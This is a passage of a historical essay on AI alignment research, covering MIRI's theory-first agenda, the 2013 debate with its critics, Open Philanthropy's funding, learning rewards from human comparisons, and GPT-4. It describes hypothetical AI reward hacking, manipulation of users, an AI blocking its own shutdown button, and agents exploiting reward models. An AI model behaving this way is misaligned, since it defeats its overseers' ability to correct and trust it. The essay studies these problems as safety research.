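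Other tasks are solvable in principle on such a computer. Suppose an indestructible box displays pictures with questions about them and scores the answers. A program could treat every possible program up to some length as a theory of how the box works. It would discard theories that contradict what it has seen, favour the shorter ones that remain, and give the answers with the highest predicted scores. It would need only these predictions, so it would never have to look inside a theory. If the program could open the box, however, the highest-scoring plan would very likely be to break in and set the score to its maximum.

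No box scores the amount of diamond in the universe, so the program would have to look inside its own model of the world, find the carbon atoms and check which ones are bonded to four others. It would also have to keep finding them after its model improved to describe protons and electrons in place of atoms. Soares concluded that an important piece of theory was missing, and that more computing power would not supply it. He called deep learning, the training of neural networks with many layers, a powerful and exciting tool for problems that people already knew how to solve in principle. He thought such problems mattered more for making AI capable than for making it safe.

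Soares supported this order of work with the history of computer chess. In 1836 Edgar Allan Poe argued that no mere machine could play the game. In 1950 Claude Shannon described a program that would play perfectly by searching through every line of play. No computer could run it, but it gave programmers an ideal to approximate, and nearly half a century later Deep Blue beat the world champion. The comparison holds only if intelligence, like chess, has an ideal solution that practical systems can approximate. Shannon could describe perfect play because chess has fixed rules and an exact definition of winning. Hanson had already asked in 2008 whether intelligence might be mostly a mass of details.

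Soares also explained why he thought testing was essential but not sufficient. His example was a 2002 experiment in which Jon Bird and Paul Layzell used an evolutionary program to design an oscillator, a circuit that produces a regular signal. One design instead used the tracks on the circuit board as a radio and picked up a signal from a nearby computer. Bird and Layzell would have missed this if they had tested the design only in a simulation that left out radio waves. The experiment is good evidence that a search process can exploit what its designers ignore, but weaker evidence for starting with theory, since they discovered the problem by testing on real hardware.

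### Karnofsky's argument for "tool AI"

Holden Karnofsky, who helped to run the charity evaluator GiveWell, had criticised the institute's plans in 2012. The institute worried about an AI that pursues a goal on its own. Karnofsky thought software might well develop differently, and gave the example of Google Maps, which shows the user a route but leaves the driving to them. An advanced "tool AI" might similarly show people possible plans and their likely results. He complained that the institute had not properly discussed this possibility. When the subject came up again in the 2013 conversation, which MIRI recorded, he stressed that he had never offered tool AI as a finished design for safety.

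Yudkowsky had replied in writing in 2012, and he and Karnofsky went over the dispute again in 2013. Karnofsky thought one objection was good: an AI's reasoning may be too complicated for anyone to follow, so users must either trust its plan blindly or throw it away. A program that could explain the reasoning would have to be intelligent itself, and might manipulate users. Yudkowsky added that a tool able to make complex plans is already directed at goals, and that people would follow its recommendations without really understanding them. Karnofsky answered that these were only possibilities, and that people might instead be able to read the output. This seemed to him much safer than trying to work out an AI's goals in advance.

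### The meeting of 27 October 2013

Karnofsky called the meeting because he and two friends often told each other that MIRI's strategy was bad, although they did not really know what MIRI was doing or why. The friends were Steinhardt, then a graduate student in computer science at Stanford, and Dario Amodei, a biophysicist there who later co-founded Anthropic. Yudkowsky and Luke Muehlhauser, then MIRI's executive director, spoke for the institute. MIRI published a summary in which Steinhardt stated the critics' positions and Yudkowsky stated his own.

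Steinhardt and Yudkowsky argued first about statistical methods. Steinhardt thought these could be very robust without strong assumptions, and he doubted that approaches based on logic would ever scale up to human-level AI. Yudkowsky trusted a statistical guarantee only within the conditions it covered. After a thousand good draws from a barrel, he would bet on the next draw from the same barrel. But he thought an AI that had rewritten itself or become far more intelligent would be in a new situation, where its past good behaviour was no longer a fair sample. Steinhardt replied that the world changes all the time, so a system that could not cope with change would fail long before it became dangerous. Yudkowsky wanted proofs about how the AI reasons, so that the risk of error would not add up each time it changed itself. He did not want to prove theorems about the outside world, which he agreed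 was a poor fit for logic.

Yudkowsky's example of a dangerous change was a version of the smiley-face story he had used against Hibbard, in which an AI makes people happy only until it has an easier way to produce smiles. Steinhardt and Amodei found this implausible. Amodei argued that the AI would need a detailed model of what pleases people to get smiles in the first place, and that it would be strange for such a system to have such a crude goal. Yudkowsky answered, as he had answered Hibbard, that the AI would understand the difference between pleasing people and producing smiles, and added that the programmers had misunderstood the AI. An AI with false beliefs can notice when its predictions fail, but no similar feedback from the world corrects a wrong goal.

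Yudkowsky and the critics then debated whether an AI would form the concept of what people really want just by learning to predict them. Yudkowsky expected it to learn what makes people say yes, including every way of fooling them. The critics thought it would also learn finer distinctions, such as the difference between a fulfilled life and an addict's pleasure. Steinhardt guessed that a person's actual desires would be one concept among perhaps a thousand in such a system, and that nothing would mark it as special.

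They also disagreed about question-answering systems. Steinhardt described a program with no goals that understands English, turns a question into a logical form and looks up the answer. He and Amodei thought people could plausibly build one. Yudkowsky thought a system without goals might be possible but would take fifty years longer to build than a safe AI with goals. He expected people to need an AI's help to build a very powerful AI, and he did not see how a system without goals could do design work. Steinhardt pointed out that programmers already had software tools to help them, and he did not expect AI below human level to have a huge effect on the development of later AI.

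Amodei thought people could protect themselves by having the AI print its internal state and what it expected to happen, and by rejecting any plan with alarming results. As a counterexample, Yudkowsky imagined asking for a factory to make proteins that cure malaria. The design might include a small AI, labelled "malaria curing efficiency modulator" in an explanation too long for anyone to follow. He said that if safe AI proved much easier than he expected, it would be because AI systems were easier to understand from the inside, and Amodei called this the centre of their disagreement. Yudkowsky thought researchers had always made a method work first and explained it afterwards. In Steinhardt's experience, researchers did both together, because nobody can debug a program without some idea of what it is doing.

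During this part of the conversation, Yudkowsky said of neural networks, "They're still there but they lost, right?" Steinhardt replied that they were "the hottest thing around". Yudkowsky then said that admirers of the older networks had enjoyed not understanding them, whereas researchers could examine the inner units of deep belief networks, a newer type, to see what categories the network was forming.

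Karnofsky wanted to leave many of the hardest problems until better tools existed, because he thought people had almost no chance of solving them without advanced tool AI. He therefore saw little sense in trying to solve them now with pure theory. Yudkowsky feared that progress would be too fast to leave time to use the tools, and he was not sure anyone could make them both very helpful and safe. Amodei suggested that an AI might keep explaining its steps and asking people whether they made sense. Yudkowsky could accept human supervision as an extra precaution in a design whose ideal version people already understood, but not as a substitute for that understanding.

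At the end of the meeting, Yudkowsky asked for an AI that would keep its shutdown button as it rewrote itself. Steinhardt first proposed a program that halts whenever it reads a 1. Yudkowsky objected that this described the computer and ignored the mind running on it, which could build a new computer without the button. Steinhardt then proposed an AI that achieves as much as it can while always obeying the shutdown signal. He agreed that such an AI might still put a hand in front of the button to stop anyone pressing it. He thought a full solution would have to wait for progress on other problems, such as how an AI should represent itself as part of the world.

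### Which alternatives MIRI had considered

MIRI had heard most of these alternatives and had arguments against them. Muehlhauser told the critics that the fastest route to human-level AI was probably "some massive kluge of machine learning and narrow AI algorithms", so MIRI was not choosing theory because it expected machine learning to fail. He objected that such a system would have the wrong structure for safety. Yudkowsky likewise had little hope of handing finished results to a team about to complete a dangerous AI. Both were applying the institute's old premise that designers cannot add safety at the end. Steinhardt challenged that premise directly at the meeting because he thought that the more safety research people did, the later in development they could apply it.

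In one case Yudkowsky had clearly missed an alternative. When Steinhardt described programs that watch an expert drive and infer the driver's goals, Yudkowsky said he had not heard of this as a form of reinforcement learning. Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell had published on the idea, called inverse reinforcement learning, in 2000. MIRI did not ignore it for long after Steinhardt raised it. Fourteen months after the meeting, Soares and Fallenstein cited Ng and Russell's paper as a good start on value learning.

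Some gaps in the agenda were deliberate. In its retitled version, *Agent Foundations for Aligning Machine Intelligence with Human Interests*, Soares and Fallenstein (2014) explain that MIRI looked for problems few others were studying. They considered it crucial to be able to prove that a program does what it should, but left this work out because an active community was already doing it. Soares observed in 2015 that many researchers were trying to make neural networks more transparent. He did not give this as MIRI's reason for staying out of that work, though it would have fit the same rule.

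Nobody at the 2013 meeting proposed studying safety by experimenting on the neural networks of the day. Karnofsky said the right laboratory was one where researchers could poke an AI, but he was describing a future laboratory. The transcript is therefore evidence of how MIRI answered proposals about advanced AI, but it cannot show that MIRI rejected small experiments that were already possible.

MIRI's hiring made its own staff less likely to suggest other approaches. Soares wrote that MIRI selected researchers for their skill in mathematics and computer science. Muehlhauser valued technical problems partly because they attracted exceptionally intelligent people, while Steinhardt questioned whether mathematicians had the best skills for the work. By 2016, according to Open Philanthropy, only one recently hired member of MIRI's staff had much practical experience of machine learning. Yudkowsky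 believed that stating a problem precisely was 50% or even 80% of solving it, and that MIRI had to do this before outsiders could help. Steinhardt and Amodei thought a description in plain English would be enough, since academics are trained to make problems precise.

### Open Philanthropy's reviews and grants

In 2016 Karnofsky was executive director of Open Philanthropy, which had to decide how much money to give MIRI. The foundation found the research so hard to judge that it organised an unusually thorough review. MIRI submitted five results from the previous eighteen months, four of them on logical uncertainty. Amodei, Steinhardt, Christiano and the interpretability researcher Christopher Olah served as technical advisers, and two of them read each of the four written papers. The foundation also commissioned reviews from seven professors and a graduate student. Daniel Dewey, who ran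 its programme on AI risk, spent about 100 hours trying to understand the agenda.

The reviewers generally found the work technically nontrivial but unimpressive. One exception was a paper by Benya Fallenstein and Ramana Kumar on self-reference in proof-checking software. Its outside reviewer thought few computer scientists could have written it. The advisers compared the five results combined to what an intelligent graduate student might produce in one to three years without supervision. They agreed strongly that the agenda was especially unlikely to help if deep learning led within twenty years to transformative AI, meaning AI that profoundly changes the world.

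This verdict was not wholly independent, since Karnofsky, Amodei and Steinhardt had all argued against MIRI's approach in 2013. The outside academics had no such history, but the foundation asked them mainly about the quality of the work and relied on its own advisers to judge whether it would make AI safer. Its sample of MIRI's work also favoured newer staff, because it wanted to know what further hiring would achieve. MIRI had predicted that reviewers would probably be unimpressed without much longer discussions, whether or not it had made real progress. If MIRI was right, the poor reviews are weak evidence against the research, but its prediction gave the foundation no better way to assess that progress.

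Open Philanthropy recommended a one-year grant of $500,000 to MIRI. It decided against $1.5 million a year for two years, which would have let MIRI hire four to six more researchers. It gave the smaller sum partly because it was unsure of its own assessment. It also credited MIRI with describing the alignment problem in detail when few others did, and it wanted people with unusual views in the field. MIRI, whose annual budget was about $2 million, called the award its largest grant to date (MIRI, 2016).

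The fifth result, which MIRI had not yet written up, changed the foundation's mind the following year. This was logical induction, a way to assign probabilities to mathematical statements before anyone has proved or refuted them. It treats the probabilities as market prices. A share in a statement pays $1 if the statement is true, so a price of 70 cents means a probability of 70%. A trader is any program that works out its trades reasonably quickly, and the prices meet the standard if no trader can make unlimited profits while risking only a limited sum. For example, if the market kept pricing true statements of some easily recognised kind at 50 cents, a trader could keep buying them and make unlimited profits, so prices that meet the standard must eventually reflect the pattern. MIRI's researchers found a program that produces such prices, but it is far too slow to use.

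A machine-learning researcher with an outstanding reputation in the field and an interest in AI safety reviewed logical induction very positively. In October 2017 Open Philanthropy recommended a grant of $3.75 million over three years, which it expected to cover about half of MIRI's budget. It explained its reasons in *Machine Intelligence Research Institute — General Support (2017)* (2017). It was still sceptical because of most of its advisers' opinions, but it now saw a stronger case that the research had some chance of being extremely valuable. It had also made more grants in AI safety by then, so it worried less that a large one would look like an endorsement of MIRI's approach. The grant came to $1.25 million a year, not far below the amount it had turned down in 2016, and larger sums followed in 2019 and 2020.

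### Dewey's estimate of the agenda's value

Earlier in 2017, Dewey gave his own probabilities in assessing the largest part of the agenda, which MIRI called "highly reliable agent design". This was the search for a complete and principled account of how an AI should reason and decide. Dewey agreed with MIRI that existing theories were unsatisfactory, that some mistakes in an AI's design could be catastrophic, and that people should worry if they could not explain what an advanced AI was doing, but he doubted whether MIRI's mathematics would provide that explanation.

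He put the chance that the theory would apply to early advanced AI at about 25%. He knew of no case in which a complete theory of this kind had helped anyone predict or fix a fault in a real AI system. He also expected more AI researchers to support MIRI's approach if it were promising, so their lack of interest lowered his estimate. He estimated about a 20% chance that a mature version of the theory would significantly help people build aligned AI if researchers did little other alignment work. He reduced this to about 10% to account for the other work they would probably do.

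Dewey was careful about treating unpopularity as evidence. He thought MIRI's work on decision theory was a significant advance in philosophy, but that social barriers and poor communication had kept most philosophers from taking it up. He considered whether the same barriers explained AI researchers' reaction and decided they probably did not, because the reviewers had understood the papers and some of the same researchers were enthusiastic about other topics on MIRI's agenda, such as corrigibility.

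Dewey preferred training AI to reason in ways that people demonstrate or approve of. He was about 75% confident that other research, especially this kind, was more promising than MIRI's. The idea came largely from Christiano, who argued that an AI need not understand human wishes perfectly. Even with a vague understanding, it would know that people do not want it to kill or manipulate them, and if it avoided such things and asked when in doubt, it could improve from there. Dewey acknowledged that very little work had been done on the approach, and that parts of MIRI's theory might turn out to be necessary for it. But he expected that if ignorance of the theory caused serious problems, some would probably show up in earlier, weaker systems, where alert researchers could notice them.

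Soares replied that MIRI did not expect an AI's code to be free of bugs or proven safe. He thought a serious design flaw would most likely result in an AI that did not work, or, failing that, one that was obviously misaligned. But the developers might then be unable to fix it in a reasonable time. He compared such flaws to a small decision in the early 1970s about how the programming language C stores text, which was still causing security holes decades later. MIRI studied basic questions because it expected the answers to help with many kinds of failure, so he did not think critics should look for a particular disaster that each theorem would prevent.

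Dewey still wanted someone to fund the work, because other funders and researchers were likely to neglect it and he thought a 10% chance of significant help was worth paying for. He wanted enough of the work to continue for people to find out if he was wrong, and he thought MIRI was already about the right size for that.

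## The turn to experiments on neural networks, 2015 to 2020

In June 2016, *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah and colleagues, 2016) listed five safety problems that researchers could study by experimenting on existing machine-learning systems. It is the best-known statement of the alternative to MIRI's mathematical approach, and all four technical advisers who reviewed MIRI's mathematics for Open Philanthropy that year helped write it. In November, Christiano, one of the advisers, went further and argued that AI built with known methods should be the largest focus of alignment research.

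### Five problems for a cleaning robot

Amodei and colleagues wrote about accidents, meaning harm that nobody intended and that comes from a badly designed system. Much of the public discussion concerned superintelligence, which they thought unnecessary to the subject and likely to make it speculative. Their running example is an imaginary robot that cleans an office. It learns by reinforcement learning, which means that it tries out actions and adjusts itself to favour those that earn more reward. It could go wrong in five ways:

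- Side effects: the robot knocks over a vase because it can clean faster that way.
- Reward hacking: it gets its reward for seeing no mess, so it switches off its camera or covers the mess up.
- Scalable oversight: it should throw away a sweet wrapper and keep a stray phone, but it cannot ask people about every object.
- Safe exploration: while trying out ways to mop, it puts a wet mop in an electrical socket.
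- Distributional shift: habits it learned in an office are dangerous in a factory.

Some of these worries were old. A robot that hides a mess from itself has the same fault as Yudkowsky's imagined AI that fills the galaxy with smiley faces. The paper added a set of remedies that a programmer could try. To prevent side effects, for example, a designer might penalise the robot for any change to the office since it started, but the robot would then try to stop everyone else from changing anything. A better version compares the office with how it would look if the robot had stood still, though standing still can itself cause harm if the robot is carrying a heavy box. Another idea is to penalise the robot for being in a position to influence much. One standard measure of influence depends on how many outcomes an agent can choose between, so a button that cuts off power to a million houses scores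 no higher than any other on-off switch. The penalty might also lead the robot to smash the vase, because doing so removes its option of breaking the vase later.

Amodei and colleagues found a lot of research on exploration and on unfamiliar environments, but much less on side effects and reward hacking. They suggested that the latter two problems had mattered little in earlier, simpler agents, since an agent may need to be sophisticated to hack its reward in a dangerous way. If so, part of the delay came from the simplicity of those agents rather than from researchers' preference for theory.

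Amodei explained his thinking in *Conversation with Dario Amodei* (2017). He said researchers had put most of their effort into getting AI to predict and act, and little into giving it complicated goals. He feared that if this continued, people would have too little practice at specifying goals by the time AI became powerful. He wanted safety work to also be valuable as ordinary machine-learning research, so that experiments would keep correcting it. That rule favours problems that already show up in existing systems, and it was as much a founding assumption as MIRI's preference for theory.

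### Christiano's case for prosaic alignment

Christiano estimated a more than 10% chance that people would build human-level AI of this prosaic kind, without a new theory of intelligence. Over the previous thirty years, learning programs with plenty of data and computing power had done surprisingly well compared with programs that depended on an understanding of how to think. He saw no convincing argument that this trend had to stop.

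He then argued that nobody knew how to align a prosaic AI. Such an AI would probably learn by reinforcement, and researchers could make a program pursue a reward that is easy to compute, but they could not make it pursue what people want. He imagined a company in which such an AI makes every decision to maximise profit. The AI might produce cheaper widgets, but it might also extort money or manipulate government policy. The shareholders would benefit only while they controlled its hardware and its reward. People could agree to use only weakened systems, but anyone who broke the agreement would gain an advantage, and a few violators might overtake everyone else.

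Christiano thought that waiting for the AI to arrive would not help much. Most of what engineers learn along the way concerns details, such as the layout of a network, and the existing alignment proposals hardly depend on these. Even if the right approach did depend on such a detail, the benefit of knowing it in advance would be limited. If the most likely possibility has a 25% chance of being true, researchers who simply work on that one have a 25% chance of doing useful work, so knowing the answer in advance would make them at most four times as productive.

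Christiano also thought the work mattered most if powerful AI came soon. He guessed that an hour of research was perhaps ten times as valuable if AI arrived within 15 years as if it came later. An AI that arrives soon is also more likely to be prosaic. And if AI turned out to need a new idea, he expected it would still use many of the same techniques.

Christiano answered opponents who thought alignment work premature by arguing that if prosaic AI is plausible, researchers may already know what powerful AI will look like. Others, mainly at MIRI, thought aligning prosaic AI was infeasible. He replied that proving this would require ruling out every possible solution, and that MIRI's arguments were nowhere near rigorous enough to do so. He added that if MIRI was right anyway, the world needed strong evidence of it, because safety would then depend on developers agreeing to hold back or to build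 AI differently.

The first reply shows that MIRI could not be certain, but to prefer its own approach, MIRI only needed to think it more likely to work. The second reply is better because it gives people a reason to try prosaic alignment even if they accept MIRI's assumptions. According to AI Impacts' later *Conversation with Paul Christiano*, Christiano still expected prosaic AI to be easier to align than MIRI did.

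Christiano's argument concerns which kind of AI to study and doesn't specify a method, so someone could accept every step and still spend years on theory. He wrote that nobody had any idea how to write code for the alignment proposals he discussed, and that researchers would need some good ideas before they knew which experiments to run. Seven months later, however, he and others published an experiment.

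### Learning a reward from human comparisons

Some tasks are easy to judge and hard to define. Most people can recognise a backflip, but few could write a formula that scores one. Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, trained agents on tasks of this kind by asking people to compare short video clips. The team, from OpenAI and DeepMind, could not have people score everything an agent did, because the agents needed hundreds or thousands of hours of practice. It therefore trained a second network, the reward model, to predict what people would say. Three processes ran at the same time:

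1. The agent acted in a game or simulation, and a standard reinforcement learning algorithm adjusted it to earn more of the reward that the reward model predicted.
2. The system showed a person two clips of the agent's behaviour, each one to two seconds long. The person chose the better one, called them equal, or said that they could not compare them, in which case the system discarded the pair.
3. Training adjusted the reward model to fit all the comparisons so far.

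The reward model scores each moment in a clip, and the clip's total is the sum of these scores. If two clips have totals *A* and *B*, the model predicts that a person will prefer the first with probability eᴬ / (eᴬ + eᴮ). Equal totals give 50%, and totals of 2 and 1 give about 73%. Chess ratings work similarly, in that the difference between two players' ratings gives the chance that one will beat the other. After each comparison, training adjusts the weights to raise the total of the clip the person chose and lower the total of the other. The team also assumed that people answer at random 10% of the time, because they make mistakes even when one clip is obviously better. To save people's time, the team trained several reward models and asked about the pairs for which the models' predictions differed most. On some tasks this worked worse than choosing pairs at random.

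To measure success, the team used tasks that already had a score and hid the score from the agent. On eight simulated robotics tasks, training with 700 comparisons nearly matched ordinary reinforcement learning with the real score. Seven Atari games were harder, even with 5,500 comparisons. Agents learned a good deal on most of them, but in Qbert they failed to beat the first level. In the driving game Enduro they did better than an agent that could see the score, because people rewarded any progress towards passing other cars. Contractors needed between 30 minutes and 5 hours per task, and they judged less than 1% of what the agents did. The team also taught a simulated robot to do backflips, a task with no existing score, using 900 comparisons in under an hour.

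When the team collected all its comparisons at the beginning and trained the reward model only on those, agents sometimes exploited gaps in what the model had learned. In Pong, one agent learned to avoid losing points but not to score, and it repeated the same volley endlessly. Asking for comparisons throughout training prevented this, because people saw the new behaviour and could rate it lower.

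### Hibbard's proposal sixteen years later

Like Hibbard's 2001 plan, the 2017 method uses a learned model of human reactions to supply the reward. But the 2017 reward model learned from deliberate judgements rather than signs of happiness, and people can judge a backflip without looking happy or unhappy. Each reward model also covered a single task, described to the contractors in one or two sentences, whereas Hibbard's was to supply a machine's basic values.

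Hibbard's 2001 design used a frozen recogniser, which is roughly the arrangement that failed in Pong. The 2017 reward model kept learning alongside the agent, as in his 2004 design.

Christiano and colleagues do not cite Hibbard. They followed the basic approach of academic experiments by Riad Akrour and colleagues from 2012 and 2014, and they cite experiments with real human feedback going back to 2009. Yudkowsky's rejection of Hibbard's idea probably did little to delay the method, since university researchers developed it without either man. The rejection may still have discouraged people at the Singularity Institute from trying the method.

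The smiley-face objection still applies in part, because many rules fit a limited set of comparisons. A follow-up, *Reward learning from human preferences and demonstrations in Atari* (2018), used only a few thousand pairs of clips, and the researchers had to take precautions, such as adding random noise to the images, to stop the reward model from overfitting. New comparisons meet the objection as long as people see the bad behaviour, recognise it as bad and can still correct it. If an agent began making smiley faces, someone would soon prefer the other clip. But Yudkowsky had also predicted that the machine would appear to work until it had the power to replace people, and experiments with agents that play Pong cannot test that prediction. Comparisons also cannot correct bad behaviour that looks good in a two-second clip.

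### MIRI's machine-learning agenda and its secret research

MIRI had joined the turn to machine learning at the start. In *Alignment for Advanced Machine Learning Systems*, Taylor, Yudkowsky and colleagues (2016) set out eight topics, such as how to make a system stop once it has achieved its goal well enough. Some of the topics overlapped with *Concrete Problems*. For instance, Taylor and colleagues wanted the network in the story of the army's tanks to notice that it had never seen a Soviet tank on a cloudy day and to ask its user about one. An existing technique keeps every rule that fits the examples so far and asks a person to label a picture that would rule some of them out. The 2017 team did something similar when it asked about the clips on which its reward models disagreed.

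MIRI, however, set a much higher standard of success. It wanted guarantees, for example, that a system would make no significant mistakes after a certain period. One existing method could produce a set of possible answers guaranteed to contain the right one about 95% of the time, but Taylor and colleagues thought this insufficient when even a single error could matter too much.

MIRI soon cut this work back. Its *2017 in review* (2018) said that the topics were still highly important but had proved less obviously tractable than its other research, and that the people working on them had moved to other projects. MIRI's *2017 Updates and Strategy* (2017) said the institute now thought it more likely that powerful AI would arrive by 2035 and resemble existing machine learning systems, partly because AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go program, had beaten the best human players without any new conceptual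 breakthrough.

MIRI's *2018 update* (2018) describes new research that sought an alternative to gradient descent, the standard method of training neural networks. The alternative was meant to be transparent from the beginning. Researchers tested their ideas by writing software, much of it in the programming language Haskell, and the institute began to recruit engineers as well as mathematicians. It did not expect the new methods to handle tasks like classifying pictures of cats any time soon. They were meant to clear up confusion about basic concepts, as was the research on agent foundations, which continued alongside. After the move to experiments, MIRI still held Yudkowsky's 2008 objection to neural networks. It thought that even major progress in making current systems robust would leave them too opaque to align.

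The institute kept most details secret because it worried that the results might help others build powerful AI sooner, and it did not want its researchers to have to weigh that danger for every finding. In MIRI's *2020 updates and strategy* (2020), Soares wrote that the project had "largely failed", in the sense that neither he nor Yudkowsky had enough hope in it to continue it as their main effort. He was unsure whether to blame the team's execution, the difficulty of the subject or the theory behind the work. By then the institute was spending more than $7.4 million a year, up from about $2.1 million in 2017. It also remained pessimistic about most other people's proposals.

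Outsiders cannot examine the research, so its failure is weak evidence about whether a safer alternative to gradient descent exists. Because of the secrecy, the rest of the field also learned very little from MIRI's largest experimental effort.

### Whether MIRI held experiments in contempt

In 2021 Adam Shimi, an alignment researcher, accused MIRI of contempt for experimental work and of valuing only decision theory and logic. He thought this attitude had put many machine-learning researchers off alignment, based on what some had told him. He had also mentored three newcomers who believed, wrongly in his view, that they needed advanced mathematics before they could contribute. He later apologised for the tone and framing of his complaint but still thought the underlying issues mattered.

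Rob Bensinger of MIRI replied that the institute had mainly done experimental work for the previous four years. He rejected the idea that anyone who doubts prosaic alignment must also oppose experiments. As he understood Yudkowsky, Yudkowsky objected that the field put pressure on networks from outside without trying to see what happened inside them, and for that reason thought relatively well of Olah's interpretability research on neural networks. Another participant pointed out that little of MIRI's experimental work was visible from outside. Its best-known publications were on decision theory and logic, its machine-learning agenda had lapsed, and outsiders knew little about its secret project except that it involved Haskell programmers.

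The discussion eventually narrowed to a disagreement about how much experiments can teach. One participant had expected larger networks to cope worse with inputs unlike their training data, and considered the result informative because it proved this expectation wrong. A defender of MIRI's view answered that neither result would have been clearly relevant to alignment. The defender argued that a powerful AI will cope well with new situations almost by definition, and that the danger, as in Soares's sharp left turn, is that its alignment will not carry over to them.

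Shimi's charge is false of MIRI's work as a whole, since the institute spent years on software experiments. It is much closer to the truth about experiments on neural networks, as MIRI's leaders expected to learn little from most of them.

### Groups with other founding assumptions

OpenAI was founded in 2015, and its safety team was far more willing to bet on known methods. Ngo reports in *What just happened?* that around 2018 Amodei wrote an internal document arguing that deep learning would keep improving with more computing power. Amodei also wanted larger language models for safety research. In 2019 he told the journalist Karen Hao that he wanted one strong enough for people to discuss human values with it and give it feedback.

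DeepMind's safety researchers also ran experiments, but mostly on agents in games and small simulated worlds. *AI Safety Gridworlds* (2017) presented simple grid-based test environments. In some of them, the reward the agent could see did not fully capture what the designers wanted. Two standard learning algorithms became good at earning the visible reward but failed those tests. The researchers had expected this, because neither algorithm had a mechanism for handling the problem.

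DeepMind also had a founding assumption that MIRI did not share, that intelligence needs embodiment, meaning a real or simulated body that acts in a world. According to Ngo, a former employee, this made the company slow to take language models seriously. He recalls that in 2019 Jan Leike, who had worked on the preference experiments, gave the safety team a talk arguing that human-level AI might be about six years away, and that almost nobody at DeepMind except Shane Legg seemed sympathetic. This is one person's recollection, and people had other reasons to doubt so short a forecast. But if Ngo is right, a group can run experiments on neural networks for years and still neglect the kind that later matters most.

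Stuart Russell set up the Center for Human-Compatible AI (CHAI) at Berkeley in 2016 with worries very close to MIRI's. He had written in 2014 that an AI's stated objective may not match human values, and that a capable system will try to preserve itself and acquire resources whatever its task. He and three colleagues modelled the problem as a game in which a person and a robot both try to satisfy the person's wishes, which the robot has to learn. Christiano and colleagues described their method as a special case of this game, in which the person can only state preferences. Amodei and colleagues discussed the game as a way to avoid side effects, although they thought practical systems were still far off. Russell's example suggests that researchers could fear a misaligned superintelligence without adopting MIRI's methods.

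### How much experimental work the field lost

The second of the four tests is whether researchers set an idea aside because of a shared assumption. The evidence that MIRI did so is fairly strong. Its leaders expected neural networks to stay too opaque to align, and in 2018 this was still a general belief rather than a conclusion drawn from failed attempts. The case is less clear for the rest of the field, because many other researchers lacked suitable agents to experiment on.

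Some experiments were possible well before 2016. Safety tests like DeepMind's, which run on a grid of squares, need so little computing power that someone could have built them in 2000. University researchers were training simple agents on human feedback by 2009. Taylor and colleagues mention a fairly weak learning program from 2013 that found loopholes in the games it played, so reward hacking did not require sophisticated agents. The 2017 team estimated that training an agent on one Atari game cost about $25 for computing and about $36 for human labour at the US minimum wage. MIRI could easily have paid for that, but it had hardly anyone with practical experience of training networks.

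Researchers could not have run the full preference experiment much earlier than 2017. DeepMind published its first Atari-playing network in 2013, and the experiment's learning algorithms dated from 2015 and 2016. The delay was therefore at most four years, and perhaps only one or two.

The third test is whether the field did less work as a result. It probably did not do much less on learning from human feedback, because Akrour and others were already working on the method and the 2017 team built directly on their results. The critics have a better case on side effects and reward hacking. Few people elsewhere studied these problems, so even two or three researchers at MIRI could have added a good deal of work. It is less clear how much they would have found, since DeepMind's grid experiments came out as the researchers expected. MIRI may also have reduced the amount of work by discouraging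 others from entering the field. Shimi's reports from newcomers and machine-learning researchers suggest this, but nobody has counted how many people stayed out of alignment for this reason.

In any case, much of today's alignment research was not yet possible. In 2021 Anthropic, founded by Amodei and other former OpenAI staff, said that general-purpose AI models had not previously been available to study. Anthropic builds such models and has an interest in presenting them as necessary for research, but earlier experience at OpenAI supports the point. Geoffrey Irving, who worked on safety there, recalled that his team struggled for a while to get language models to follow instructions before deciding to make the models stronger. Before about 2019, then, the field could have missed a few years of small studies on simple agents, but not experiments on a model that could hold a conversation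 about what people want.

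## What language models showed about the founding assumptions

OpenAI released GPT-4 in 2023. It was roughly the model Amodei had wanted in 2019, one that people could discuss human values with. It answered moral questions sensibly and usually did what its users meant. People could now check the founders' premises, and the positions of the critics who met them in 2013, against an AI with fairly general abilities, though it was far short of the superintelligence that most of the premises are about.

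### Barnett's argument about human values

Matthew Barnett (2023) argued in the LessWrong post *Evaluating the historical value misspecification argument* that MIRI's leaders should now expect alignment to be easier than they had thought. His argument concerned what MIRI called value identification, the problem of producing an explicit function that scores any outcome roughly as people would. A designer could in principle connect such a function to a program that maximises whatever score it receives. An AI that merely understands human values does not supply this function, because it might lie or stay silent. Barnett did not accuse MIRI's leaders of thinking that a superintelligence would fail to understand people.

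Barnett thought GPT-4 was close to supplying the function, because anyone could describe an outcome, ask whether it was good, and get an answer nearly as reliable as an average person's. He did not claim that GPT-4 cared about good outcomes.

One of Barnett's main examples was a parable from Yudkowsky's *The Hidden Complexity of Wishes* (2007). A man's mother is trapped in a burning building, and he has a machine that produces any outcome he specifies. He asks for her to be as far as possible from the centre of the building. The gas main explodes and throws her body into the air. If he rules out explosions, she falls from a window and breaks her neck. Yudkowsky concluded that no wish smaller than the whole of human morality is safe. Barnett also cited a 2017 talk in which Soares told the story of Mickey Mouse's enchanted broom, which is instructed to fill a cauldron and floods the room. Soares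 called the story a fairly realistic picture of AI. Language models seldom misread instructions in this way.

Yudkowsky replied to Barnett's post that he had not thought at any time since 1996 that it would be hard for a superintelligence to predict what people approve of. In his view, the complexity of human values matters because designers have to build all of it into the AI's goals. He had argued in 2013 that feedback from the world corrects an AI's false beliefs but not its goals. In 2024 he added a note to the parable saying it was about how much information human values contain, not about AI.

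Another participant restated the dispute in those terms. If human values contain a lot of information, designers are unlikely to hit on them by chance. But if designers can write "ask GPT what is good", a very short instruction now points to roughly the right values. A defender of MIRI answered that "phone a random person and ask what is good" is just as short, and nobody thinks it solves alignment. Critics of that comparison replied that a person on the phone is slower and less informed than a superintelligence, whereas a language model inside the AI could follow all of the AI's reasoning. That is a fair point, but it assumes that the AI already acts on the answer, which is the part MIRI called hard.

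Another weakness of Barnett's function is that a judge can be reliable about ordinary outcomes and still misjudge strange ones, and a powerful program searching for the highest score will tend to find those mistakes. The agent that learned to repeat one volley in Pong exploited a reward model's mistakes in this way on a small scale. Barnett thought it unreasonable to demand better than human judgement, because Yudkowsky's parable asks only for the judgements a person would make. That answers the objection that GPT-4's moral views are too ordinary, but it does not show that they would remain reliable under such a search.

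### What MIRI had written before language models

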